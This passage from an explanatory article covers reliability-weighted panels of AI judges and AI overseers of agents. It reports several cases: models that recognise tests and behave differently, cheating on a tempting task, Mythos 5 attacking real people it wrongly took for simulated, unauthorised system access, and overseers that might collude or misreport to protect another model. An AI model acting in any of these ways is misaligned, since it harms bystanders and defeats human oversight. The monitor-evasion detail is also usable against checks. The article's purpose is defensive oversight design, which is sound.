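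| Penalty lottery (Komiyama and colleagues) | Exaggerating to gain influence at any later time, if questions are unrelated | Fake identities; lying for an outside reward |
| Peer prediction | Hiding an unusual opinion, if others are honest | Coordinating on one answer or a cheap signal |
| Spot checks against trusted answers | Copying or coordinating instead of judging | Taking care only on recognisable checks; lying about one important item |
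| Influence limiter | Large total damage from up to n identities | Saving up credit for one important item; using more than n identities |

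## What happens when AI judges are weighted by reliability?

In experiments since late 2025, panels of AI judges weighted by reliability have usually agreed with human ratings slightly better than equally weighted panels of the same judges. The gains are largest when a panel mixes strong and weak judges. Weighting helps little among the strongest models, because they are about equally accurate and tend to be wrong about the same items. The judges gained nothing from a high weight, so these experiments test only whether an organiser can measure reliability well enough, without testing the effects of incentives.

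### Learning weights from ratings alone

Developers often have ratings from several AI judges but few human ratings to check them against. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) estimates reliability from the judges' ratings alone. It works like the Dawid–Skene model but also uses the order of the rating scale, on which a 4 is closer to a 5 than to a 1. On a five-point scale, Dawid–Skene estimates 20 probabilities for each judge, while AGORA estimates five numbers.

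The method assumes that every item, such as a news summary, has a hidden quality θ, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The probability that a judge gives the item a rating of at least k is

1 / (1 + e^−(αθ − βₖ))

where α is the judge's reliability and the thresholds βₖ describe how harsh the judge is. Suppose a judge has an α of 2 and a threshold of 1 for a rating of at least 4. This judge gives at least a 4 to 27% of average summaries and to 73% of summaries one standard deviation better. If α were 0.2 instead, the figures would be 27% and 31%, so the ratings would reveal very little about quality.

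Like Dawid–Skene, the method alternates between estimating the items and estimating the judges:

1. Start with rough values for each judge's α and thresholds.
2. For each item, use these values and the ratings to calculate how probable each level of quality is.
3. Re-estimate each judge's α and thresholds to fit the ratings as well as possible, averaging over those probabilities.
4. Re-estimate how closely the rated dimensions, such as coherence and relevance, go together.
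5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the numbers settle.

An item's score is its average estimated quality, converted back to the rating scale. In step 4, a summary's coherence ratings can inform the estimate of its relevance.

Both re-estimation steps include some shrinkage. In step 3, a penalty stops α from becoming infinite when a judge's ratings fit almost perfectly, which is the same problem as a perfect score on a short test. In step 4, the method adds a few imaginary items whose dimensions are unrelated. With four dimensions, it adds five such items, which make up 9% of the data if there are 50 real ones.

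The result is close to a weighted average in which each judge's weight is α² × v. The factor v is large when the item's quality is near one of the judge's thresholds, and small in quality ranges where the judge gives nearly every item the same rating. The factor α² is equivalent to the 1/σ² rule, because doubling α halves a judge's typical error. If two judges have the same thresholds but α values of 2 and 0.2, the first gets 100 times the second's weight on an average summary.

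### How much of the gain comes from weighting?

Ahn drew 100 panels of five judges from a pool of ten language models and compared each panel's combined scores with human ratings. The data sets were SummEval (1,600 news summaries), Topical-Chat (360 replies in conversations) and WMT22 (19,725 translated passages). The figures below are rank correlations, which equal 1 when two rankings are identical and are near 0 when they are unrelated.

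| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat | WMT22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.543 | 0.703 | 0.434 |
| Average without the highest and lowest rating | 0.558 | 0.705 | 0.438 |
| Average without the judge who agrees least with the others | 0.562 | 0.710 | 0.437 |
| AGORA, correcting harshness only | 0.551 | 0.703 | 0.435 |
| AGORA, with reliability weights added | 0.564 | 0.718 | 0.439 |
| AGORA, with links between dimensions added | 0.568 | 0.729 | 0.439 |

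The full method improved on the plain average by 0.025, 0.026 and 0.005. The reliability weights contributed 0.013, 0.015 and 0.004 of this, and the rest came from correcting for harsh judges and linking the dimensions. On SummEval, simply dropping the judge that agreed least with the others achieved about three quarters of the full gain.

AGORA beat the plain average in at least 95% of the panels on every data set. But all 100 panels came from the same ten models, so they provide much less evidence than 100 separate experiments would.

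Ahn also proves that weighting needs fewer items to beat the plain average when judges differ more in reliability. If the spread in reliability doubles, the number of items needed falls to about a quarter. The proof assumes that judges' errors are unrelated once an item's quality is known.

### Weights from comparisons

Many developers ask AI judges which of two answers is better instead of asking for ratings. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, assume that a judge prefers model i's answer to model j's with probability

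1 / (1 + e^−γ(sᵢ − sⱼ))

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the models' quality scores and γ is the judge's reliability. The method finds the scores and reliabilities that best fit all the comparisons. With equal weighting, every γ is 1.

Eighteen AI judges compared answers from 45 language models. The researchers measured how many comparisons the weighted and unweighted methods each needed to come close to their own rankings from the full data. The weighted method needed fewer, which shows that its rankings stabilize with fewer comparisons but not that they are more accurate. The researchers also tested a panel of six weak judges and two strong ones, using the weighted method's full-data ranking as the reference. This choice favored the weighted method, whose ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the reference, compared with 0.83 for the unweighted one.

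Their test on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers, is fairer because it uses a human standard. Ten AI judges ranked 20 models, and the correlation with the human ranking was 0.970 with equal weights and 0.996 with reliability weights. With the reliability weights, GPT-4 rose from third place to first. This is a clear improvement, but it comes from one set of old models. On another benchmark, MT-Bench, both methods put five models in the correct order.

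Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, used a similar formula for eight small models but fitted it to each judge's stated probabilities instead of simple choices:

| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the judges' probabilities | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| Ranking model with equal weights | 0.494 | 0.585 |
| Ranking model with reliability weights | 0.505 | 0.598 |

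Most of the improvement came from fitting a single consistent ranking to the comparisons, and reliability weights added only 0.011 and 0.013. On SummEval, the best judge alone scored 0.504 with the equal-weight ranking model, so the weighted panel of eight was hardly better than its best member. But an organiser without human ratings wouldn't have known which judge was best.

This method detects unreliable judges largely by their inconsistency. If a judge prefers summary A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking can fit all three choices. Across the eight judges on SummEval, reliability estimates correlated at 0.90 with consistency and 0.72 with accuracy. But a judge who always preferred the longer summary would be perfectly consistent and would get a high weight. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges share such a bias, the method can't distinguish them from a majority that is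 right.

### Choosing judges item by item

Giving a judge a single weight treats it as equally reliable on everything. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, instead estimate each judge's reliability on each item. For every judge and task, they use data already rated by human experts to train a program. It predicts whether the judge's score will be close to the expert's from features of the text such as its length, readability and topic.

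For a new item, the system selects the judges with the highest predicted reliability and weights their scores in proportion. If it selects three judges with predicted reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, their weights are 45%, 30% and 25%.

The researchers tested the system with ten language models. In one task, the models judged whether documents retrieved by an AI system supported its answers. The researchers measured agreement with experts by Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of items that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The plain average of all ten judges scored 0.58, the best single judge 0.63, fixed weights 0.65, and the item-by-item system 0.68. Fixed weights therefore achieved most of the improvement over the plain average. Ignoring ties, the plain average ordered about 79% of pairs correctly and the item-by-item system 84%.

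Fixed weights did worse than the plain average when the task was to judge whether answers were complete:

| Data set | Plain average | Fixed weights | Item-by-item selection and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| ASQA | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| QASPER | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

One possible reason is that the researchers set the fixed weights using all the data sets together, so the weights may not have suited any one of them. The item-by-item system changes both the panel's members and their weights, so these results don't show how much each change contributed.

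This approach needs many human ratings from the same kind of material. When Li and colleagues trained the system on some subject areas and tested it on others, only some of the patterns it had learned carried over.

### How often do AI judges make the same mistakes?

Better weights can do little about errors that judges share, and AI judges share many. The last column below gives the number of independent judges equivalent to the panel, calculated as J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ).

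| Panel | Average correlation between errors | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Five answers from one Qwen3 model | 0.94–0.97 | 1.0 |
| Five answers from one MiniMax model | 0.66–0.71 | 1.3–1.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Three Gemini models | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of models and prompts | 0.36 | 2.6 |
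| Five small open-weight models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |

The first two rows use correlations from *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026). Asking the same model several times is the cheapest way to fill a panel, but the extra answers barely improve accuracy. On 419 deliberately difficult comparisons, the smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. These differences could easily be due to chance. Yang and colleagues found that panels of models from different families also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

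*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often leading models from different developers err together. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 comparisons from the RewardBench benchmark. They erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated. In the wider set of leading models tested, the average error correlation between models from different developers was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini models.

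Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the benchmark. If a reference answer is wrong, judges who answer correctly all appear to make the same error. Suppose three judges each have an apparent error rate of 8%, and 3% of the reference answers are wrong. Those wrong reference answers alone could produce a correlation of about 0.35, even if the judges' real errors were unrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that deliberately changing up to 10% of the reference answers barely affected the correlation between small models. But this is weak evidence about the leading models, which make so few errors that wrong reference answers could account for a much larger share of their apparent errors.

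Mixing model families helps in some cases. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels for online shops, reports error correlations of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. Among the small models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were more correlated within families than between them on one data set, but slightly less so on another. A developer therefore has to measure shared error on the task itself and can't infer it from which company made each model.

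### When can weighting change the result?

Weighting often achieves nothing among strong judges. The three leading models on RewardBench have accuracies of 91% to 93%, so their log-odds weights would range from about 2.3 to 2.6. Any two of these weights add up to more than the third, so the weighted vote always matches a simple majority, which was right 93.3% of the time.

Weighting has more room to improve accuracy in a panel that mixes leading and small models. On RewardBench, the errors of the two groups had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised the accuracy of a simple majority from 90.0% to 91.5%, and from 67.3% to 71.3% on a second data set, about safety. Part of these gains may come from having an odd number of judges, because tied votes counted as wrong. The three best models alone still did better on RewardBench than the mixed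 panel of 11.

Hossain and colleagues gave all 11 judges an equal vote. The small models averaged 66% accuracy and the leading ones 89%, so their log-odds weights would be about 0.7 and 2.1 if their errors were unrelated. These weights would stop five small models from outvoting three or more leading ones. They would probably improve the panel, but the researchers did not test this.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* gives a more pessimistic result. On three tests of reasoning about short texts, the nine judges' majority vote was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than it would have been if their errors had been independent. Dawid–Skene and accuracy-based weights closed at most 11% of this gap, a gain of at most about 2.4 points over a simple majority, even when the researchers used the correct answers to set the weights.

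The paper concludes that the problem is shared errors, not the method of combining votes. This is mostly right, but following the best judge alone would have helped more than the weights did. On one test the best judge was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%, so following that judge would have closed almost half of the gap. On another, the figures were 91.2% and 88.7%, and on the third the two were about equal. In *SynthAVE*, by contrast, the panel beat all of its members, although its 21 judges were equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones.

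Knowing which judges share errors may not improve on a simple majority either. Hossain and colleagues designed rules that give less credit to agreement between judges with related errors, and a program that chooses between these rules and a simple majority. The program used 100 human-labelled examples from each of eight data sets about factual accuracy, and chose the simple majority every time.

### Favouring one's own family

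AI judges can also have something like a conflict of interest. Goel and colleagues found that they tend to favour models similar to themselves, which extends earlier findings that judges favour their own answers. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) lists preference for one's own model family among the documented problems with AI judges. A high reliability weight increases the damage from this bias, as it did when Ana favoured a former student's paper.

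The comparison model of Xu and colleagues allows the same language model to be both a judge and a candidate, but it has no term for a judge favouring its own answers. If most of the judges come from one family, their agreement about that family's answers will also make them look reliable. A simple precaution is to leave out judges from the same family as the model they are judging. Different panels then judge different models, so the organiser also has to correct for how harsh each panel is.

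### Finding biases that judges share

When judges agree that an answer is good, the scores alone can't show whether they are responding to its quality or its length. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) addresses this by changing features that shouldn't matter, for example by adding formatting, removing repetition or swapping the order of two answers. The same judges then score the new version. If the content is as good as before, any change in the scores reveals a bias.

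Suppose three judges score an answer 6, 6 and 5, then score it 8, 8 and 5 after someone pads it with filler. The first two judges seem to share a bias towards length. VoirDire compares many pairs of original and altered answers to find which combinations of judges' scores change most when surface features change. It then reduces the variation along those combinations in all the scores. For example, if another answer scores 2, 2 and 1 points above the judges' respective averages, halving the first two judges' shared deviation changes these to 1, 1 and 1.

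The method then chooses weights that make the combined score vary as much as possible between different answers and as little as possible between two versions of the same answer. Judges whose scores differ more between versions generally get lower weights.

On six tasks with two possible answers, Shin and Sala used panels of 20 small models and found these accuracies:

| Data set | Plain average | Majority vote | VoirDire |
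|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 55.1% | 51.7% | 64.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 59.6% | 57.7% | 65.8% |
| HelpSteer3 | 51.7% | 49.0% | 61.0% |
| CivilComments | 71.5% | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| MT-Bench | 61.3% | 60.0% | 62.4% |
| LIAR2 | 66.5% | 67.8% | 68.6% |

The gains over the better of the two simple methods range from 0.8 to 9.5 percentage points. On six rating tasks with panels of 11 models, VoirDire reduced average error by 3% to 50% compared with the better simple method. It beat the other methods tested on every data set except CivilComments, where CARE, a method that looks for shared biases in the original scores alone, reached 74.7%.

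These gains are larger than those from most of the other weighting methods, but the judges were weak and had more room to improve. On Chatbot Arena and HelpSteer3, the simple methods were barely better than guessing. Shin and Sala also used labelled examples to choose which changes to make and how strongly to correct for them, while a plain average needs no labels.

A more direct test measured how far the combined score moved when a language model added rich formatting or references to an answer. On a 10-point scale, formatting moved the plain average by 0.51 points and VoirDire's score by 0.30. References moved the plain average by 0.33 and VoirDire's score by 0.23. The correction also worked on related changes that the researchers had not used to set it up.

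VoirDire can correct only for biases that its changes reveal. It gives more weight to scores that vary between answers, whatever the reason, so a shared prejudice about some topic could survive and even gain influence. The changes must also not affect quality, which is hard to guarantee. For example, removing repetition may improve an answer.

### Sending doubtful decisions to people

An organiser can also use such changes to decide when not to rely on the panel. Ba and colleagues calculate a risk score for each decision without using the correct answer. The score rises when the panel is undecided, when individual judges' probabilities don't fit the pattern of the others, and when the verdict depends on the order of the answers or the wording of the instructions. On one Chatbot Arena item, all the judges chose the same wrong answer, but their probabilities were unusually sensitive to the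 order of the answers, and the item got a risk score of 0.97 out of 1.

Averaged over five benchmarks, the majority was wrong on 14.7% of decisions in the half with the safest scores, compared with 17.4% when the researchers chose the safest half by how far the judges' average probability was from 50%. The new score was also better at finding errors on which at least 80% of the judges agreed. It worked with a simple majority, Dawid–Skene and three other ways of combining votes, so an organiser can use it however the votes are weighted. Ba and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't guarantee that a decision is right, especially when judges share a bias.

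### From grading text to overseeing agents

Nearly all of these experiments used texts that people had already rated or labelled. Overseeing an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, is harder in several ways.

Serious misconduct may be rare, which would cause the same problem as the rarity of cancer does in breast screening. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 labelled actions will contain about one harmful example, far too few to show how often each overseer misses harm.

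Records of an agent's work can also be very long. Li and colleagues analysed three judges and found that all became worse at checking whether an answer was supported by its sources as the answers got longer. One of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did about as well as the others on short answers but much worse on long ones. Weights based on short texts could therefore favour the wrong overseer.

The texts in these experiments were also not written to deceive the panel, apart from a few tests with added formatting or references. An agent that tries many versions of an action could find errors that the overseers share. If a panel wrongly accepts 2% of bad versions and the agent tries 50 unrelated ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%. Changing the weights won't help with a bad version that every overseer accepts.

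On the other hand, the judges in these panels all read the same text, while overseers of an agent can examine different kinds of evidence and may therefore share fewer errors. If so, weighting could help panels of overseers more than it has helped panels of judges. A developer could check for shared errors by testing the overseers on the same known harmful actions and counting how often they miss the same ones, provided that the agent behaves in tests as it does in real work.

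## Can an AI overseer's record be trusted?

A developer can test an AI overseer far more often than a conference can test a reviewer, so luck distorts the overseer's record much less. But the record can go out of date within weeks, and it comes from tests that the overseer may recognise. A long record is useful for setting weights only if the overseer assesses real work as it does test cases.

### What is easier to measure in an AI

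AI judges can answer thousands of questions with known answers, while few people answer enough to separate skill from luck. Ba and colleagues collected 589,050 judgements from 17 AI judges on 17,325 Chatbot Arena items, two from each judge on each item. A measured accuracy of 80% on 17,325 questions has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, compared with 9 points for someone who answers 20. A developer with that much data could usually detect a difference of little more than one point between two judges.

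An AI can also judge the same item again without remembering its first answer, which is hard to arrange with a radiologist. The developer can change one detail and see whether the verdict changes. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, the smallest Qwen3 model changed 32% of its verdicts and MiniMax-M2.7, a much stronger judge, changed 14.7%. Nobody needs to know the right answer to run this check, because a judge that prefers a different answer after the swap must have been wrong at least once.

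Finally, a developer can run each overseer separately so that none sees another's verdict. Conference reviewers lose this independence when they discuss a paper. Separate runs prevent copying, but they don't stop two models from making a mistake that both learned in training.

### Records that lapse

A human reviewer's skill changes slowly, but a developer may replace an AI overseer several times a year. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September, and its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 is dated 22 September. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). A developer who always used the newest model would have changed overseers three times in ten weeks.

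A larger or newer model isn't always a better judge. Yang and colleagues made 18 comparisons between a model and the next larger or newer one in its family. After they allowed for the number of comparisons, only two showed a clear improvement, both between the two smallest Qwen3 models. The largest Qwen3 model scored slightly lower than the smallest on two of the four data sets, though these differences could be due to chance.

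The developer can use the old version's record as a weak starting point by counting it as a small number of imaginary answers, as in the shrinkage method described earlier. Suppose the old version got 4,500 of 5,000 test questions right, and the new version gets 160 of its first 200. Pooling the two records gives an accuracy of about 90%, which depends almost entirely on the old version's answers. If the developer instead counts the old record as 20 answers, 18 of them right, the estimate is 178 out of 220, or 81%. Running all 5,000 questions again would be better, if the questions and their answers haven't entered the new model's training data.

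Keeping an old model as overseer avoids these changes, but the agents it checks will still change. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, defines *monitorability* as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular AI system. Monitors typically read an agent's actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), also from the institute, reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than its researchers had expected. An unchanged overseer that caught 90% of last year's misconduct may therefore catch a smaller share of this year's.

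### Too few real cases

The best record would come from real misconduct, but serious cases are extremely rare. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did). That search missed a group of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

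Four cases are too few to show how reliable an overseer is. An overseer that misses half of all serious incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time. These four also came from tests built by the same outside partner and had the same cause, a configuration mistake that connected Claude to the internet. They therefore provide less information than four unrelated cases would.

Overall accuracy is useless here, because an overseer that approved every one of the 481 million transcripts would be wrong only four times. The developer has to measure sensitivity and specificity separately. It can estimate specificity well from ordinary work, because almost all of that work is harmless. To measure sensitivity, it has to use milder misconduct, which is more common, or create harmful examples. But an overseer that is good at catching minor misconduct may not be good at catching serious cases,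 and it may recognize artificial examples.

### Do overseers recognise tests?

Advanced models often suspect that they are being tested. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's work, in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The institute also found that every model in an earlier set of tests, including Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from real use when asked to.

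A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't always appear in its written reasoning. In June 2026 Anthropic reported significant rates of test awareness and of reasoning about being graded in Mythos 5, some of which the model did not write out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters for weighting only if it changes what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses some evidence on this from the system card for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined transcripts of Anthropic's behaviour tests. An AI judge then scored how far the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. In 43% of transcripts the score was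 high enough to connect the awareness to a specific choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema points out that the card gives little idea of whether these choices made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

Other evidence suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behavior substantially or barely at all. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave two models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Adding a sentence that described the task as part of a benchmark reduced Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The author calls these results very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work and one kind of change to one task.

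The opposite happened during one of UK AISI's security tests in July 2026, when Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the situation in simulations and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. An overseer that thought a case was simulated might likewise check it less carefully, so its test record would understate its skill. However, these studies examined models carrying out tasks, and we don't know how much test recognition affects models that check others' work.

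### What test recognition does to the weights

The danger for weights depends on how differently an overseer behaves in tests and in real work. An overseer that always suspects a test has an accurate record, because it behaves the same way everywhere. The 96% figure describes only the test, so it can't show how large this difference is.

Suppose an overseer catches 95% of harmful actions when it suspects a test and 60% when it doesn't. It suspects a test in 96% of tests but only 10% of real work. Its measured sensitivity is 94%, but in real work it catches only 64%. If it wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions in both settings, its weights should be:

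| Verdict | Weight from the test record | Weight it deserves in real work |
|---|---|---|
| "Harmful" | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| "Harmless" | 2.7 | 1.0 |

The test record shows fairly well how seriously to take this overseer's alarms, but it makes the overseer's all-clears look much more reliable than they are. Weighting by the record would also favour this overseer over one that catches 85% of harmful actions in both tests and real work, although the second is much better in real work.

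The models in Anthropic's measurements and in peralice's experiment clearly differed in how they responded to tests, so part of an apparent difference in skill between overseers may come from this. The overseers' relative weights would change less if all their test results were inflated equally.

A developer can look for this problem by asking a separate copy of the overseer to sort test items from real ones. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined how often four models drew this distinction unprompted and whether they could draw it when asked. If the copy can tell the items apart, the developer should make the weights much more equal. If it can't, that is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model might hide this ability.

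Failures on tests are still informative. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought the situation was simulated. A developer can therefore reasonably lower an overseer's weight after it misses an obvious case, but be slower to raise the weight of one with a perfect score.

### What does an AI overseer gain from a high weight?

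The honesty theorems of Freeman et al. and others assume an assessor who wants influence. An AI overseer may have no such aim. Often the developer's software stores the overseer's weight in the panel, the model never sees it, and each check starts without any memory of the last. If the developer also never trains the model on the results, the weighting rule can't encourage it to report honestly or dishonestly. A proper scoring rule is still a good way to measure such an overseer, but the guarantee of honesty is not an extra reason to use one.

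Training can change this if the developer rewards an overseer for its score or weight, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earns more reward. Suppose the evidence in some type of case justifies a 70% chance of harm, but the other overseers usually estimate 10%. Training the overseer on its Brier score, with correct outcomes, pushes its estimate towards 70%, while training it to agree with the panel pushes its estimate towards 10%. The scoring rule therefore matters even if the model never develops a general aim of gaining influence.

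Selection between models can have a similar effect. If a developer keeps the versions with the highest weights and builds their successors from them, habits that raise a model's weight will spread, including working harder on tests. Many kinds of training could also teach a model to look for whatever a grader wants, and it could do the same when told that its verdicts affect its weight. Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 reasons about being graded makes this plausible, but doesn't show that the model tries to maximise its influence.

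Even for an overseer trained to maximise its weight, the theorems fail to guarantee honest reports in several situations:

- **The labels are wrong.** An overseer may be sure that an action is harmful but expect an 80% chance that human labellers will call it harmless. It gets the best expected Brier score by reporting 20%, because the rule rewards it for predicting the label.
- **The developer investigates only flagged actions.** If an overseer reports a 30% chance of harm, which triggers an investigation, its expected Brier score is 0.21. If it reports 5% and no other overseer flags the action, nobody scores the report. Under multiplicative weights, where every scored error lowers the weight, silence is safer. Investigating a random sample of unflagged actions reduces this temptation.
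- **The overseer has another aim.** *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that using many models as scorers increases the risk that they will cooperate with the model being trained to hide its misalignment. An overseer that did this would be accepting a lower weight in exchange for protecting the other model, as Ana might to help a former student.

Copies of one model are a bigger problem for the panel's accuracy than for the theorems. Under the Weighted-Score Update, copies with the same belief can't raise their combined share of the weight by misreporting. That share falls in proportion to their loss, so they do best by minimising that loss, as a single assessor does.

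### A panel of five overseers

Suppose a developer has five overseers that estimate how harmful an action is. All five are equally accurate, each with an error variance of 1. Three come from one model family, and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8. The other two each come from a different family, and their errors are uncorrelated with those of any other overseer.

The earlier rule for correlated errors gives the weights. For each of the three related overseers, v + 0.8v + 0.8v = 1, so v = 0.385. For each of the other two, v = 1. The five values add up to 3.15. Dividing each value by this total gives each related overseer 12% of the weight, or 37% for the family, and each of the others 32%.

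With these weights, the expected squared error is the reciprocal of the total, 1/3.15 = 0.32, the same as for about 3.2 independent overseers. With equal weights, the family would have 60% of the weight and the expected squared error would be 0.39, the same as for only about 2.6 independent overseers.

The developer will have to estimate the correlations, but errors in the estimate make little difference to the family's best share:

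| Correlation within the family | Correlation between families | Family's best share | Independent overseers the panel is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 41% | 3.4 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 37% | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 34% | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 39% | 1.7 |

A developer who doesn't know the correlations could give each family a third of the weight. If the correlation within the family is 0.8, this raises the expected squared error by less than 1%. The last row is probably the most realistic, because leading models from different developers also share many errors. In that row, the family's best share hardly changes, but the panel is worth about half as much.

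The same shares work well if the overseers vote. The two outsiders have 63% of the weight, so they decide when they agree, and the majority of the family decides when they don't. The result is the same as giving the family one vote and each outsider one vote. If every overseer were right 90% of the time and the three related ones always voted alike, equal votes for all five would let the family decide every case, and the panel would be right 90% of the time. With a single vote for the family, the panel would be right 97% of the time.

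### Adding unannounced tests and a cap

So far the developer has used only the overseers' relationships. The developer can learn whether some overseers are more accurate than others by mixing harmful test cases into their ordinary work. If the panel checks 10,000 actions a day and 1% of them are tests, each overseer gets 1,000 harmful cases in ten days. That many cases are enough to measure a sensitivity of 90% with a standard error of about one percentage point.

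If all five overseers receive the same tests, the developer can also estimate how correlated their errors are. Two overseers that each miss 100 of 1,000 cases should have about 10 misses in common if their errors are unrelated, but about 82 if the correlation is 0.8. Test cases made by adding a harmful step to copies of real transcripts would probably look more like ordinary work than invented stories would.

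Realistic tests can't prevent all suspicion. At 100 tests a day, tests that show harmful actions would vastly outnumber real cases of serious misconduct, so an overseer that saw apparent misconduct could reasonably guess that it was a test. This suspicion does little damage if the overseer can't tell these tests from real harmful actions, because it will then flag both. After updating an overseer, the developer should run a larger batch of tests.

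Next, the developer can cap any one family's share at, say, 40%, and divide the rest among the other families in proportion to their weights. The cap has to apply to families because capping each model separately would not stop three copies of the same model from controlling the panel.

Suppose the tests suggest that the family's errors have half the variance of the others'. The formula would then raise the family's share from 37% to 54%, enough for its three members to win any vote by agreeing. If the test results are right, capping the family at 40% increases the expected squared error by about 7%. If the family did well only because it recognised the tests, and all five overseers are equally accurate in real work, the cap reduces the error by about 11%. The cap also guarantees that no family can approve an action by itself. That protection seems worth a modest increase in error until the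 developer has good evidence that overseers behave the same way in tests and in real work.

If the agent being checked is from the same family as the three related overseers, the developer could go further and ignore those overseers' all-clears while still acting on their alarms. An overseer that protects a related agent would have little reason to raise a false alarm about it.

### When one alarm should be enough

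A weighted average can hide a warning. If one of the outsiders estimates a 90% chance that an action is harmful and the other four overseers estimate 2%, the weighted average is 30%. If the warning comes from a member of the family instead, the average is only 13%. A developer who responded only to averages above 50% would ignore both warnings.

Whether to investigate depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose one action in 100,000 is seriously harmful, and each overseer catches 60% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. An alarm from one outsider multiplies the odds of harm by 60. If the developer counts the family as one opinion, its silence and the other outsider's silence each multiply the odds by about 0.4. The chance of harm is then about one in 10,000. A vote would clear the action. But if the harm would cost $1 million and a review that prevents it costs $50,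 the review prevents about $100 of harm on average and is worth doing.

If an action could cause serious, irreversible harm, any single strong alarm should therefore lead to human review, whatever the overseers' weights. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as a way to trigger automated safeguards or human review, and here the safeguard could hold the action until a person has looked at it. Acting on one alarm is even more justified when that overseer has evidence the others lack, such as the agent's internal activity, because the others' silence is then much less informative.

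Only strong alarms should go straight to people, because reviewers' time is limited. If each of the five overseers wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, and their false alarms are unrelated, they will send people about 490 of every 10,000 harmless actions. Raising the threshold so that each wrongly flags only 0.01% reduces this to about five, but the panel will then miss more of the less obvious harmful actions. The developer could send weaker alarms to another AI check first, as Anthropic did in its transcript search.

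Under the single-alarm rule, an unreliable or dishonest overseer can waste reviewers' time but can't get a harmful action approved. It could still raise so many false alarms that people overlook a real one. Reviewing only each overseer's strongest alarms, up to a daily limit, would contain this problem without silencing any overseer. Weights are useful for deciding which alarms people examine first, and for routine decisions, such as grading answers, where one mistake does little harm.

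People can dismiss correct alarms too. When an automated grader marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, peralice at first thought the grader was wrong, because the model's explanations sounded honest. A closer look showed that the explanations didn't match the code. Reviewers should therefore check what an agent did before reading its explanation.
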